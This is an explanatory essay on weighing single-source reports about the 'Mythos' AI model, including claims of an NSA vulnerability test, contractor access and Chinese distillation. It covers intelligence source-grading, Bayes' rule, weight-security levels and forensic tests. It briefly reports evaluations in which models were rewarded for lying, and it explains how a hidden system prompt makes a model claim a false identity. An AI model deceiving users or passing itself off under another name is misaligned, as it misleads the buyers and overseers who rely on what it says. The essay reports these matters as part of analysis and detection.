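The Economist quoted the line in an article on 14 June. About a week later it spread across social media, where some users presented it as the NSA confirming a breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* pointed out that the NSA had made no public statement. The headline of Mishra's (2026) summary for the news app Inshorts, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped the word "almost".

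Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* made two further changes. It turned Warner's "our classified systems" into systems belonging to the NSA, and it gave the date of his remark, 11 June, as the date of the test, which he had not specified. The second error mattered more because it placed the test one day before the export controls, and the site suggested that the test supplied the missing context for them.

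Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote its article, tried to correct the record on 21 June. In a post on X, quoted in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*, he said it would be a mistake to read the line literally and that he should have added caveats. He wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". This was an inference, as "surely" suggests, but Tom's Hardware reported it as an established fact about the test. The correction, like the original claim, was stated with more certainty when it was repeated.

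Two days later, AP published new information from a US official in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together under Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but this did not mean that it had been able to exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and an attacker still has to find a way to use it to get in.

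The official confirmed Warner's claims about speed and about the sensitivity of the systems. The official also said the agencies had brought the model in to look for flaws, which rules out an outside attack. This casts doubt on "broke into" but doesn't refute it, because the official did not say whether Mythos later exploited any of the flaws. Finley did not report any comment from the official on "almost all", the most alarming part of the quotation.

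This second source had weaknesses too. It was one unnamed person, and the stated reason for anonymity, "to discuss the matter", is the kind of formula Corbett had objected to. Finley did not report how the official knew. Under AP's rules the person should have been in a position to have direct knowledge, and what the official said is consistent with that. Someone who had seen the results would probably distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a senator repeating a conversation could easily lose the distinction. But the government has reason to play down holes in its classified networks, just as Warner had reason to stress them. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

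Other sites, including SecurityWeek, soon carried the AP story, which added readers but no evidence. A commenter on the forum Hacker News posted what they said was an update from The Economist, in which a US official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. If the update is genuine, that official could be a second source or the same person AP cited.

Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. Still, the better account of the test came just twelve days after the hearing. It probably helped that Warner had named the general, because reporters then knew which agency to ask and what event to ask about. Semafor's article gives reporters much less information to follow up.

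## How far one source should move belief

Intelligence agencies often have to assess reports from a single informant, and they have developed methods for grading them. These methods can help a reader judge how much Semafor's article raises the probability that a China-linked group used Mythos, but they cannot show whether one did.

### Grading the source and the story separately

NATO members grade intelligence with the Admiralty code, in which an officer gives the source a letter and the information a number. The code probably goes back to John Godfrey, who ran British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War.

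| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The officer grades the source and the information independently. A known liar may bring a story that other people confirm (E1), and an excellent source may pass on something that contradicts everything else the officer knows (A5). An F means only that the officer has no basis for judging the source, who may be very good.

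An outside reader has to give Semafor's source on China an F, because nobody outside the newsroom can look up the track record of "a person familiar with the matter." The number depends on the claim. The claim that officials had a suspicion deserved a 3 on the day of publication, and it deserves a better grade now if the suspicion was about SK Telecom, since people on both sides of the dispute have described it. The claim that someone with Chinese ties got into Mythos without permission is perhaps also a 3. It is unconfirmed, but it is plausible and fits with April's events, when members of a private chat group got in. Any stronger claim, such as that the Chinese government holds a copy of the model, gets a 6 because the article contains nothing to grade.

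Albergotti and his editor could reasonably have given higher grades. They presumably knew the person's track record, so they could replace the F with a B or a C. They may also have heard details they could not print, which might improve the number. But they could not have given the claim a 1 on this person's word alone, because a 1 requires other sources.

Readers can't adopt the editor's grade, because they don't know what it was or what it was based on. They can grade Semafor itself on its public record. A good grade would make it more likely that a real person in a position to know something said these words to a reporter, but it would not help much in judging whether that person was right about China.

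### Curveball

American intelligence agencies confused the two kinds of grade in the case of an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. The WMD Commission, which investigated the agencies' errors about Iraqi weapons, described the case at length in its 2005 report to the president.

Curveball had left Iraq and wanted asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service handled him and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out almost 100 reports based on his account. He claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, and that he had been on site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

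The DIA's human-intelligence branch did not try to check whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the WMD Commission that the branch was only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job. The analysts could not question him, but they checked his reports against earlier intelligence and found them detailed and technically plausible. They discounted concerns that he drank and was hard to control. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate on Iraqi weapons called him a defector "deemed credible". The commission concluded that "credible" apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible, though an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgment of the man. The Admiralty system grades the two separately, with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

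The volume of reporting also made the evidence look broader than it was, because a hundred reports from one man are still one source. The WMD Commission told the president in a letter that his daily briefings had overstated the case for Iraqi rearmament through "repetition of questionable data". The commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* describes a related fault, "layering", in which analysts built broad assessments on earlier ones and left out the earlier doubts. Something similar happened to the Mythos claim when other outlets rewrote it, though over days rather than years.

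Analysts believed Curveball partly because of repetition and partly because three other informants, with one report each, seemed to support him. One, also an asylum seeker, retracted his statement after the invasion. Another came to the DIA through an Iraqi exile group, and the CIA had judged him a fabricator months before the October estimate. The DIA issued a warning about him but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it. The third also proved problematic.

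Analysts also had documents and satellite pictures that fitted parts of Curveball's story. In a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer objected that this evidence showed only that he had been to the place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A liar who had once visited could have described it equally well. Her objection did not prevail. When pictures contradicted him by showing a wall across the path his mobile trailers supposedly took, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence.

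Few senior officials knew how much depended on this one man. A CIA division chief recalled that a representative of the service handling Curveball told him over lunch that the source might be a fabricator. The chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile plants to the United Nations. He later said the head of the CIA and his deputies had assured him the intelligence was "solid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

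After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA was finally able to question him in March 2004, concluded that he had made up his reports, and withdrew them all. Its officers thought he had lied to get permanent asylum. One had already noticed that he became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card.

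The Associated Press's rule on single sources allows an exception when an authoritative person provides a wealth of detail. Curveball's lies cast doubt on that exception, because he provided more detail than almost any newspaper source does, and that detail was a main reason analysts trusted him. But people remember Curveball because he was wrong, so his case is a poor guide to how often single sources are right.

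### Words for probability

Congress told the intelligence agencies in a 2004 law to express uncertainty properly, and they have had written standards for this since 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues the current versions.

Directive 206, or ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, deals with sources. Analysts have to describe the quality of the sources behind their judgments, which can include a source's access, motives and possible bias. They should also cite the most original source available. An analyst who found the Mythos claim in The Executive Brief would have to trace it back through The Verge to Semafor, and would end up with one source instead of three. Under the directive, the label "a person familiar with the matter" might become something like "an official who attended the meetings on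 export controls, has not seen the underlying intelligence and favours tighter controls". (This description is invented.)

Agencies remove the sourcing from the intelligence assessments they publish. If the government ever released an assessment of Chinese access to Mythos, outsiders would probably get its conclusions without the sourcing needed to check them.

Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), fixes the meaning of seven expressions:

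| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Outsiders can use this scale to interpret official statements. When American agencies judged in September 2026 that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of distillation by six companies, the word should have meant a probability between 55% and 80%. "Suspected", Semafor's paraphrase of the White House view, is not on the scale. An official may suspect something that he thinks has a 10% chance of being true, especially if it would be disastrous if true.

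Analysts must also distinguish their confidence in a judgment from the probability of the event. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone who says 50% because he knows nothing about a subject should have low confidence, and a single good document might move his estimate to 5% or 95%. Because readers easily confuse the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

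A research paper from NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, points out that the directive did not define the confidence levels, so in practice analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, had written and edited thousands of assessments and recalled that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The contributor wrote that analysts were "quite unlikely" to use it, defining that as less than 30% of the time, a range that matches none of the seven bands.

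### Bayes' rule

The directive tells analysts which word goes with a probability, but they still have to arrive at one. Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

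The prior is the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before Semafor's article, a reader gave a 10% chance to the claim that a China-linked group got into Mythos without permission. Suppose also that officials would suspect an intrusion 60% of the time if one had happened and 20% of the time if it had not, and that half of all such suspicions reach a reporter. A report like Semafor's would then appear 30% of the time if there had been an intrusion and 10% of the time if there had not, a ratio of 3.

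| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Semafor's report | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Semafor's report, plus an outlet that cites it | 3 × 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Semafor's report, plus an independent source of equal strength | 3 × 3 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Semafor's report, plus a forensic finding with a ratio of 20 | 3 × 20 | 60 to 9 | about 87% |

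Semafor's report more than doubles the probability of an intrusion but leaves it "unlikely" on the directive's scale. Nolan and the Washington Examiner added no evidence by repeating the claim, because both would have repeated it whether or not it was true. A forensic finding, such as a server log that only an intruder would have left, raises the probability much more than a second source does, because an innocent explanation for it is harder to find.

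The second source can raise the probability to 50% only if it knows about the intrusion independently of the White House's suspicion. If another official only confirmed that the White House had been suspicious, the estimate would stay at 25%, because the example already assumes that the suspicion was real. The CIA officer made much the same objection to the evidence that seemed to support Curveball. An engineer at one of the Glasswing companies who had noticed strange logins would be a better second source, provided the White House's suspicion had not come from him. Real sources often overlap partly, as when two people read different summaries of the same report. A ratio of 1.5 might then be fair, which would raise 25% to about 33%.

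A motive to leak usually lowers the ratio. Suppose some officials want a better justification for the export controls and would tell reporters about a Chinese intrusion whether or not one had happened, which adds ten percentage points to the chance of a report in either case. A report now appears 40% of the time if there was an intrusion and 20% of the time if there was not. The ratio falls from 3 to 2, and the reader ends up at about 18% instead of 25%. The report counts for less even if the leaker is honest, because it would have been more likely to appear even if nothing had happened.

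A statement against the speaker's own interest should move belief more than one that serves it, because the speaker has little reason to make it if it is false. When a person close to Anthropic confirmed that the White House had asked the company to cut off SK Telecom, that was therefore stronger evidence than another official saying so.

The 25% comes from invented numbers, so nobody should quote it as the probability that China got into Mythos. Under any reasonable choice of numbers, though, an outlet repeating another's claim adds almost no evidence, and a leaker's motive matters even if the leaker is honest. Trying other numbers also helps show which ones matter. With a ratio of 3, a reader who started at 2% ends at about 6%, while one who started at 30% ends at about 56%, so two people can read the article in the same way and still disagree about what probably happened.

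### Where a prior could come from

The best prior probabilities come from counting past cases. An insurer can count how many houses in a town were burgled last year, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often foreign governments gain access to frontier models. Only a few companies make these models, the models change every few months, and spies who succeed do not disclose it.

The closest available substitute for a count of such thefts is the record of known incidents, which is also incomplete. In April 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* covered a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. National security officials and data centre operators had told its researchers about one attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. This is some evidence that such thefts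 happen, but the published account does not name the victim or the thief. Nobody can calculate a rate from one case without knowing how many data centres there were and how many thefts went unnoticed.

The prior also depends heavily on what the claim means. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by June, and thousands of people inside them could probably use it. It would be surprising if none of them had any tie to China. A prior of 10% would be far too low for the claim that someone with such a tie had access, and probably far too high for the claim that a Chinese spy agency had copied the weights within days of Mythos 5's release. Semafor's wording covers much of the range between these claims, so readers have to decide which claim they mean before they pick a number.

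Counting the same evidence twice would also move belief too far. Someone might start from a high prior because the government had just imposed export controls, then raise it further because Semafor reported that a suspicion lay behind those controls. That would count the suspicion twice. The overlapping accusations of distillation against Chinese companies carry a similar risk.

A prior can also become too strong for evidence to shift. American analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to repeat the mistake. The WMD Commission found that by 2002 they were in effect requiring proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons. In a memorandum quoted by the commission, the CIA took years of fruitless searches for the mobile plants as a sign that "they are well hidden". Someone who is already sure that China has Mythos could explain away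 server logs with no sign of access in the same way.

### RAND's security levels

Another way to form a prior is to ask how hard a theft would be. For theft of a model's weights, the usual yardstick is a scale of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level is a set of security measures meant to stop a particular class of attacker:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest.
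3. Criminal syndicates and untrustworthy insiders.
4. The ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. The top-priority operations of the very best of those agencies.

Ordinary commercial security products are enough for level 1. Level 5 includes isolating the systems that hold the weights from other networks, and measures that were not yet feasible in 2024. The researchers also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. For example, they thought an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have a more than 80% chance.

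On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times published a rating that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The rating came from two unnamed people, as Daily Sabah noted, but Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarised other support for the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said under her own name that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had also acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods, and added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

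This is much better sourcing than Semafor had for its claim about China, though Rosen and the two unnamed people may have relied on the same assessments. Anthropic's admission is the strongest part, because a company that sells security tools has little to gain from saying that its own security falls short, although wanting the government's help gives it some interest in saying so. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, which could be true at almost any level on the scale.

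If the rating is right, a determined state would have a good chance of stealing weights from either company, so a reader should raise the prior for such a theft. But the rating cannot show whether a theft happened, because a company with level 3 security would have the same rating whether or not anyone stole its model. Evidence of a theft would have to be something the theft produced, such as an unexplained transfer of several terabytes or a copy of the model running somewhere it should not be.

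The rating is even less relevant to the claim about Mythos, because RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its weights. Someone using a stolen login from a Glasswing member would not need access to the weights.

Weak security can make a report of theft less convincing, because officials who know the defences are poor will suspect a theft more readily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a newspaper reports on one official's word that China has stolen a model's weights. A reader who started at 10% raises the prior to 15% because of the RAND rating, and a report with a ratio of 3 would then bring the probability to about 35%. But if officials who know about the weak defences wrongly suspect a theft 30% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio falls to 2 and the reader ends up at about 26%. A reader who had never heard of the rating, and so started at 10% and used a ratio of 3,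 would end up at almost the same figure, 25%.

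## What technical corroboration would look like

The kind of foreign access determines where to look for forensic evidence of it. Someone who sends prompts to Mythos leaves traces with Anthropic or with the customer whose login they used. Someone who copies the weights may leave traces only in a data centre's traffic logs. A company that trains its own model on Mythos's answers may leave some traces in that model.

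### Records of queries

A person needs an account and a network connection to query a closed model, and usually has to pay. The developer can therefore see when the account was opened, which card or invoice was used to pay for it and which internet (IP) addresses the prompts came from. Each request also carries metadata, such as the name and version of the program that sent it, and the prompts themselves can reveal what the user was working on. If a customer reaches the model through a cloud platform, the platform rather than the developer may hold most of these records. If several employees share a login, only their employer can work out who was using it.

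Anthropic's February 2026 account of distillation campaigns is a good public example of how a developer pieces such records together. The company attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "with high confidence" based on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic used metadata to trace activity to individual DeepSeek researchers, and in Moonshot's case matched it to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

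Most of these traces are weak evidence alone. An IP address identifies the last machine that a prompt passed through, so a Chinese group can appear to be in Seoul, and a tourist in Beijing can be mistaken for such a group. A shared payment card links accounts, but the card may belong to a reseller with hundreds of unconnected customers. Metadata that points to a named engineer is stronger evidence, though an engineer who was quietly using Claude to fix his own code would leave it too. The combination of traces is persuasive because few innocent explanations account for all of them.

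Outsiders have to take the combination of evidence on trust. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post gives conclusions and totals without addresses or account records, and its one sample prompt is an approximation. Withholding the details is defensible because publishing them would show future distillers what to hide and might expose innocent customers. An independent examiner could still inspect the logs in confidence.

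The totals also depend on how Anthropic sorted the traffic, which nobody outside the company can check. The reported exchanges average roughly 670 per account, and Anthropic described resellers that mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. One account could therefore carry both a laboratory's bulk queries and a student's homework questions. The post does not explain how the company separated them. A sorting error would affect the reported size of the campaigns more than the conclusion that they took place.

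Companies usually keep payment records for years for accounting and tax purposes, but they often delete prompts and network logs much sooner. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not store their prompts at all. This could matter for Mythos, because if a group gained access in April, its prompts might have been gone by the time officials began asking questions in June. If Anthropic searched its logs and found nothing, that would be reassuring only for the period and accounts the logs still covered.

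### The contractor case of April 2026

In April, members of a private chat group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview. The case is a useful comparison because the published story began much as Semafor's did. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) attributed its account to "a person familiar with the matter", who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. But Bloomberg's reporters had also seen documentation, and according to The Next Web, the group gave them screenshots and a live demonstration.

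Screenshots prove little, since anyone with an image editor can make one. A live demonstration is much harder to fake, because the group has to produce a sensible answer on the spot. It shows that the group could reach a working model at that moment, but it doesn't fully establish which one, because a web page labelled "Mythos" could be passing the prompts to a publicly available model. A reporter can reduce that doubt by checking which address the software connects to, or by setting a task that public models fail.

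The source was also unusually well placed. In the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, Bloomberg's source appears to be the contractor's worker whose access the group used. That worker would know first-hand how the group got in, and would risk losing their job, and perhaps being prosecuted, by admitting it.

Anthropic's response supports the story without confirming it. The company told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The model and route match the source's account. Slashdot reported that Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access reached beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. How much weight that deserves depends on what the vendor recorded and how much of it Anthropic had examined by then.

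The evidence makes it very probable that outsiders used Mythos Preview, but several other parts of the story rest mainly on the group's own account. Its members reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days after Bloomberg's report that they still had access. The claim of harmless use most needs checking, because an intruder would make it whether or not it was true. A demonstration of harmless prompts cannot rule out harmful ones on other days, though prompt logs could.

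The case is not evidence of Chinese access, though it makes another failure of the controls around Mythos easier to believe.

Semafor's source, by contrast, passed on other people's suspicion and, as far as readers know, provided no document or demonstration. Bloomberg's story also gave Anthropic a date, a route and a kind of contractor to investigate. Semafor's referred to "a China-linked group" without a date or route, so traces of the group could be anywhere in the records of about 200 organisations.

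A reporter and a developer could together have settled whether there was access in either case. The reporter makes up an odd sentence, without arranging it with anyone beforehand, types it into the supposed Mythos and notes the time. The developer then searches its logs for that sentence. A match in Mythos traffic would show which model and login were used, and would be very hard for an intruder to forge. The method fails if the provider does not store prompts, and it relies on the developer to report the result honestly.

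### Resellers who advertise Mythos

In June 2026 people on social media also claimed that Chinese resellers were selling access to Mythos. Anthropic's account of proxy services shows that a trade in model access exists, but a listing for "Mythos" doesn't prove that the seller supplies it, since he earns more by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one.

Another possible explanation, given the dates, is that a reseller advertised Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, as Mythos itself. Fable 5 was on public sale from 9 to 12 June, so a reseller with an ordinary account could have done this that week without breaking into anything.

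Asking the model for its name does not help much. *Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models this way, and 38 gave an identity other than their own. It excluded 25 more because every available provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts on to many models, had inserted a hidden system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's question). A reseller can likewise insert the single line "You are Mythos" to make a different model give that name.

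Models tend to accept such a line. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 study by researchers in the MATS mentoring programme, tested seven models by telling them they were something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told it was Kimi and agreed all ten times.

A genuine model may get its name wrong even without a hidden instruction. According to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong name only when asked in Chinese. A buyer in Shanghai could therefore receive the Claude model they paid for and still see it give another name in its first reply.

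Statistical tests are more reliable because they compare many answers and don't rely on what the model calls itself. The tester picks perhaps 50 prompts, collects ten answers to each from both the genuine model and the reseller's interface, and uses a formula to score how much the two sets differ. Even two sets from the same model will differ somewhat, since its word choice is partly random. So the tester mixes the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets, scores the difference, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than ten of the random splits differ as much as the original sets did, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the interface is probably serving something other than the genuine model.

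Even one prompt, repeated several times, can help tell two models apart. In an example with invented numbers, Mythos returns "otter" half the time when prompted to name an animal, while a cheaper public model does so one time in ten. A buyer runs the prompt ten times and gets "otter" once. That result would occur about 1% of the time with Mythos and about 39% of the time with the cheaper model, so the likelihood ratio is about 40 in favour of the cheaper model. Fifty prompts can distinguish models that differ much less.

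A difference doesn't always mean fraud, because a hidden system prompt, a setting that makes answers more random, or a compressed copy of the right model would also produce one. Filters can too. When the MATS researchers sent politically sensitive questions to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own interface, 40 of 48 requests returned errors before reaching the model. Comparing those results with K3 running on another machine would mostly have measured the filter.

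The test is harder to run for Mythos because it needs a large set of genuine answers, which only Anthropic and its approved customers can supply. An outsider can still compare the reseller's "Mythos" with publicly sold models. If its answers are indistinguishable from those of an older Claude model, the advertisement is almost certainly false. If they match Fable 5's, the result is ambiguous, because Mythos and Fable 5 use the same underlying model and differ mainly where the safeguards take effect.

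If a reseller was supplying Mythos, his customers' prompts had to go through an approved organisation's login or to a stolen copy of the model. If they went through a login, Anthropic should be able to find the traffic, and a buyer could help by sending an unusual sentence through the reseller for Anthropic to search for. A match would show that someone in China was selling access, but not who was buying it.

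### Traces of copied weights

Copying a model's weights means moving a very large file, which is visible to anyone monitoring the transfer. At one gigabit per second, four terabytes take about nine hours to transfer. The developer or the operator of its data centre may have storage logs that record which account read the file, and network logs that record how much data left the building and where it went. If an insider carried the file out, the evidence may instead be on a laptop or an external drive that investigators have to find and seize.

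These traces can lead to both false alarms and missed thefts. Developers often copy their own weights, for example to a new data centre or to a cloud company that runs the model for customers, so a transfer of several terabytes is usually routine. If a transfer is encrypted, the network log may show only its size and destination. An intruder with an administrator's powers may also be able to delete the logs. An unexplained gap in them is suspicious, though faulty equipment causes gaps too. The best evidence is a set of records that fit together, such as records showing that an account read every part of the weights while its owner was asleep, and that a transfer of the same size then went to an address the company doesn't recognise.

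Insider cases can produce better public evidence than remote intrusions, because prosecutors have to present their evidence in court. When prosecutors tried Linwei Ding, the former Google employee who took confidential files, his lawyers could examine and dispute the evidence.

The strongest evidence would be a copy of the model found outside the developer's systems. Investigators could compare its weights, the numbers set during training, with those of the original. A model has so many weights that two separate training runs would never produce the same set. Further training of a stolen copy changes the weights, but usually so little that the resemblance remains obvious.

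Someone who can only query the suspect model must rely on statistical tests, and a match doesn't show whether a server in another country is running a stolen copy or belongs to a reseller forwarding every prompt to Anthropic. A shutdown, such as that of Fable 5 on 12 June, would help distinguish the two. If a service had kept producing new answers after that date that matched Fable 5's earlier ones, that would have been good evidence that a copy was running outside Anthropic's control.

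The absence of a public copy is stronger evidence against theft by criminals who want to sell the model than against theft by a state that wants to use it, because a spy agency doesn't need to offer its copy to anyone.

### Traces of distillation

Anthropic lists three warning signs of distillation in a developer's query records: a huge volume of queries concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. In its example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such request is not evidence of distillation, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

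The type of task can be more revealing than the volume. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, and a busy software company could send as many for ordinary reasons. But Anthropic said the accounts had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which is what a developer needs to teach another model to reason. They had also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, using such grades to determine which attempts to repeat. The accounts had also asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

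Each type of request has legitimate uses. Researchers ask models to explain their reasoning, and companies use one model to grade another's customer service. An innocent explanation becomes less plausible when the same accounts do all this in bulk, under false names, with metadata that links them to a rival laboratory.

The accused company's training records would show whether it trained its model on answers from the suspected source model, but it has no reason to publish those records. Outsiders have to look for resemblances between the two models instead, as several did when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

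### Kimi K3 and Fable 5

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) covered the post the next morning. CyberScoop's later article, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, dated the accusation to June, which would be before K3's release. It also reported that American agencies repeated the claim about Fable in a September advisory.

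Kratsios did not say what the information was. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that he also said Moonshot's internal distillation platform could switch quickly between different ways of reaching American models. American developers could have seen the switching in their own logs, but the claim about an internal platform would have to come from a source inside Moonshot, an interception there, or a guess based on the traffic. These would differ greatly in strength as evidence. If the information came from Anthropic's logs, the White House and Anthropic are a single source for this claim. Other American developers might not be independent either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun sharing data on such attempts in April, according to The Insider's *White House accuses the Chinese creators of the most powerful open AI model, Kimi K3*.

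Moonshot had denied earlier accusations but had not answered Kratsios when NDTV published its story. China's Ministry of Commerce replied, rejecting the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, objected to the lack of evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled".

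Several researchers had noted that the timing makes the accusation harder to support. Fable 5 went on sale 37 days before K3 came out, and Anthropic withdrew it after three days on sale. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without giving a source, that Moonshot had been evaluating K3 internally by April or May. If he is right, Fable cannot have shaped most of K3's training, though it could still have contributed to a late round. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax switched rapidly to a new Claude model, which suggests that a company with accounts already in place can start collecting outputs very quickly.

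The exchanges attributed to Moonshot in Anthropic's February figures took place before Fable was on sale, so they can support the claim that Moonshot learned from Claude, but not the claim that it learned from Fable.

Shortly after the release, users posted screenshots of responses in which K3 gave its name as Claude. The MATS researchers tried to reproduce this on 17 July by asking K3 who it was, with no other instructions. Four of ten responses gave the name Claude, which is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 69%. None of the other six models gave a false name under the same conditions. The researchers repeated the test on 20 July and got the name Kimi all ten times. They suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Evidence of this kind may last only days unless someone records it. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, which would let anyone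 run the tests on a copy that the company could not change.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found a more specific trace. He wrote the opening of K3's reply himself and let the model continue. The MATS researchers report that K3 then produced dated product codes for Claude models, such as one ending in 20251101. According to *Moonshot, Revisited*, he concluded that K3 had learned from an older Claude model and not from Fable 5.

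The codes make it more likely that K3 was exposed to Claude material, but it would be strange for K3 to have learned them from Claude's answers, because real Claude models never give these codes when talking about themselves. K3 could have learned them from stored records of queries, which often include the model's code next to each answer, or from the public web, where programmers post software that contains them.

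Shared web data is also the main innocent explanation for a model calling itself Claude. People publish a lot of text written by Claude, and a company that collects web pages for training will gather some of it without ever prompting Claude. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that Moonshot's earlier models Kimi K2 and K2.5 also had a consistent tendency to call themselves Claude. Both predate Fable, so this tendency is not evidence of distillation from Fable in particular. A distiller could also replace "Claude" with "Kimi" in the data before training, as one commenter on the MATS study pointed out, so a model that never calls itself Claude may still have learned a lot from it.

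The MATS researchers looked beyond the name to K3's behaviour. In tests that rewarded lying, K3 lied about 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also near zero, but so was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the resemblance does not single out Claude. Habits of phrasing separated the models better:

| Share of answers with the feature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
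| Contains "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| Contains a long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

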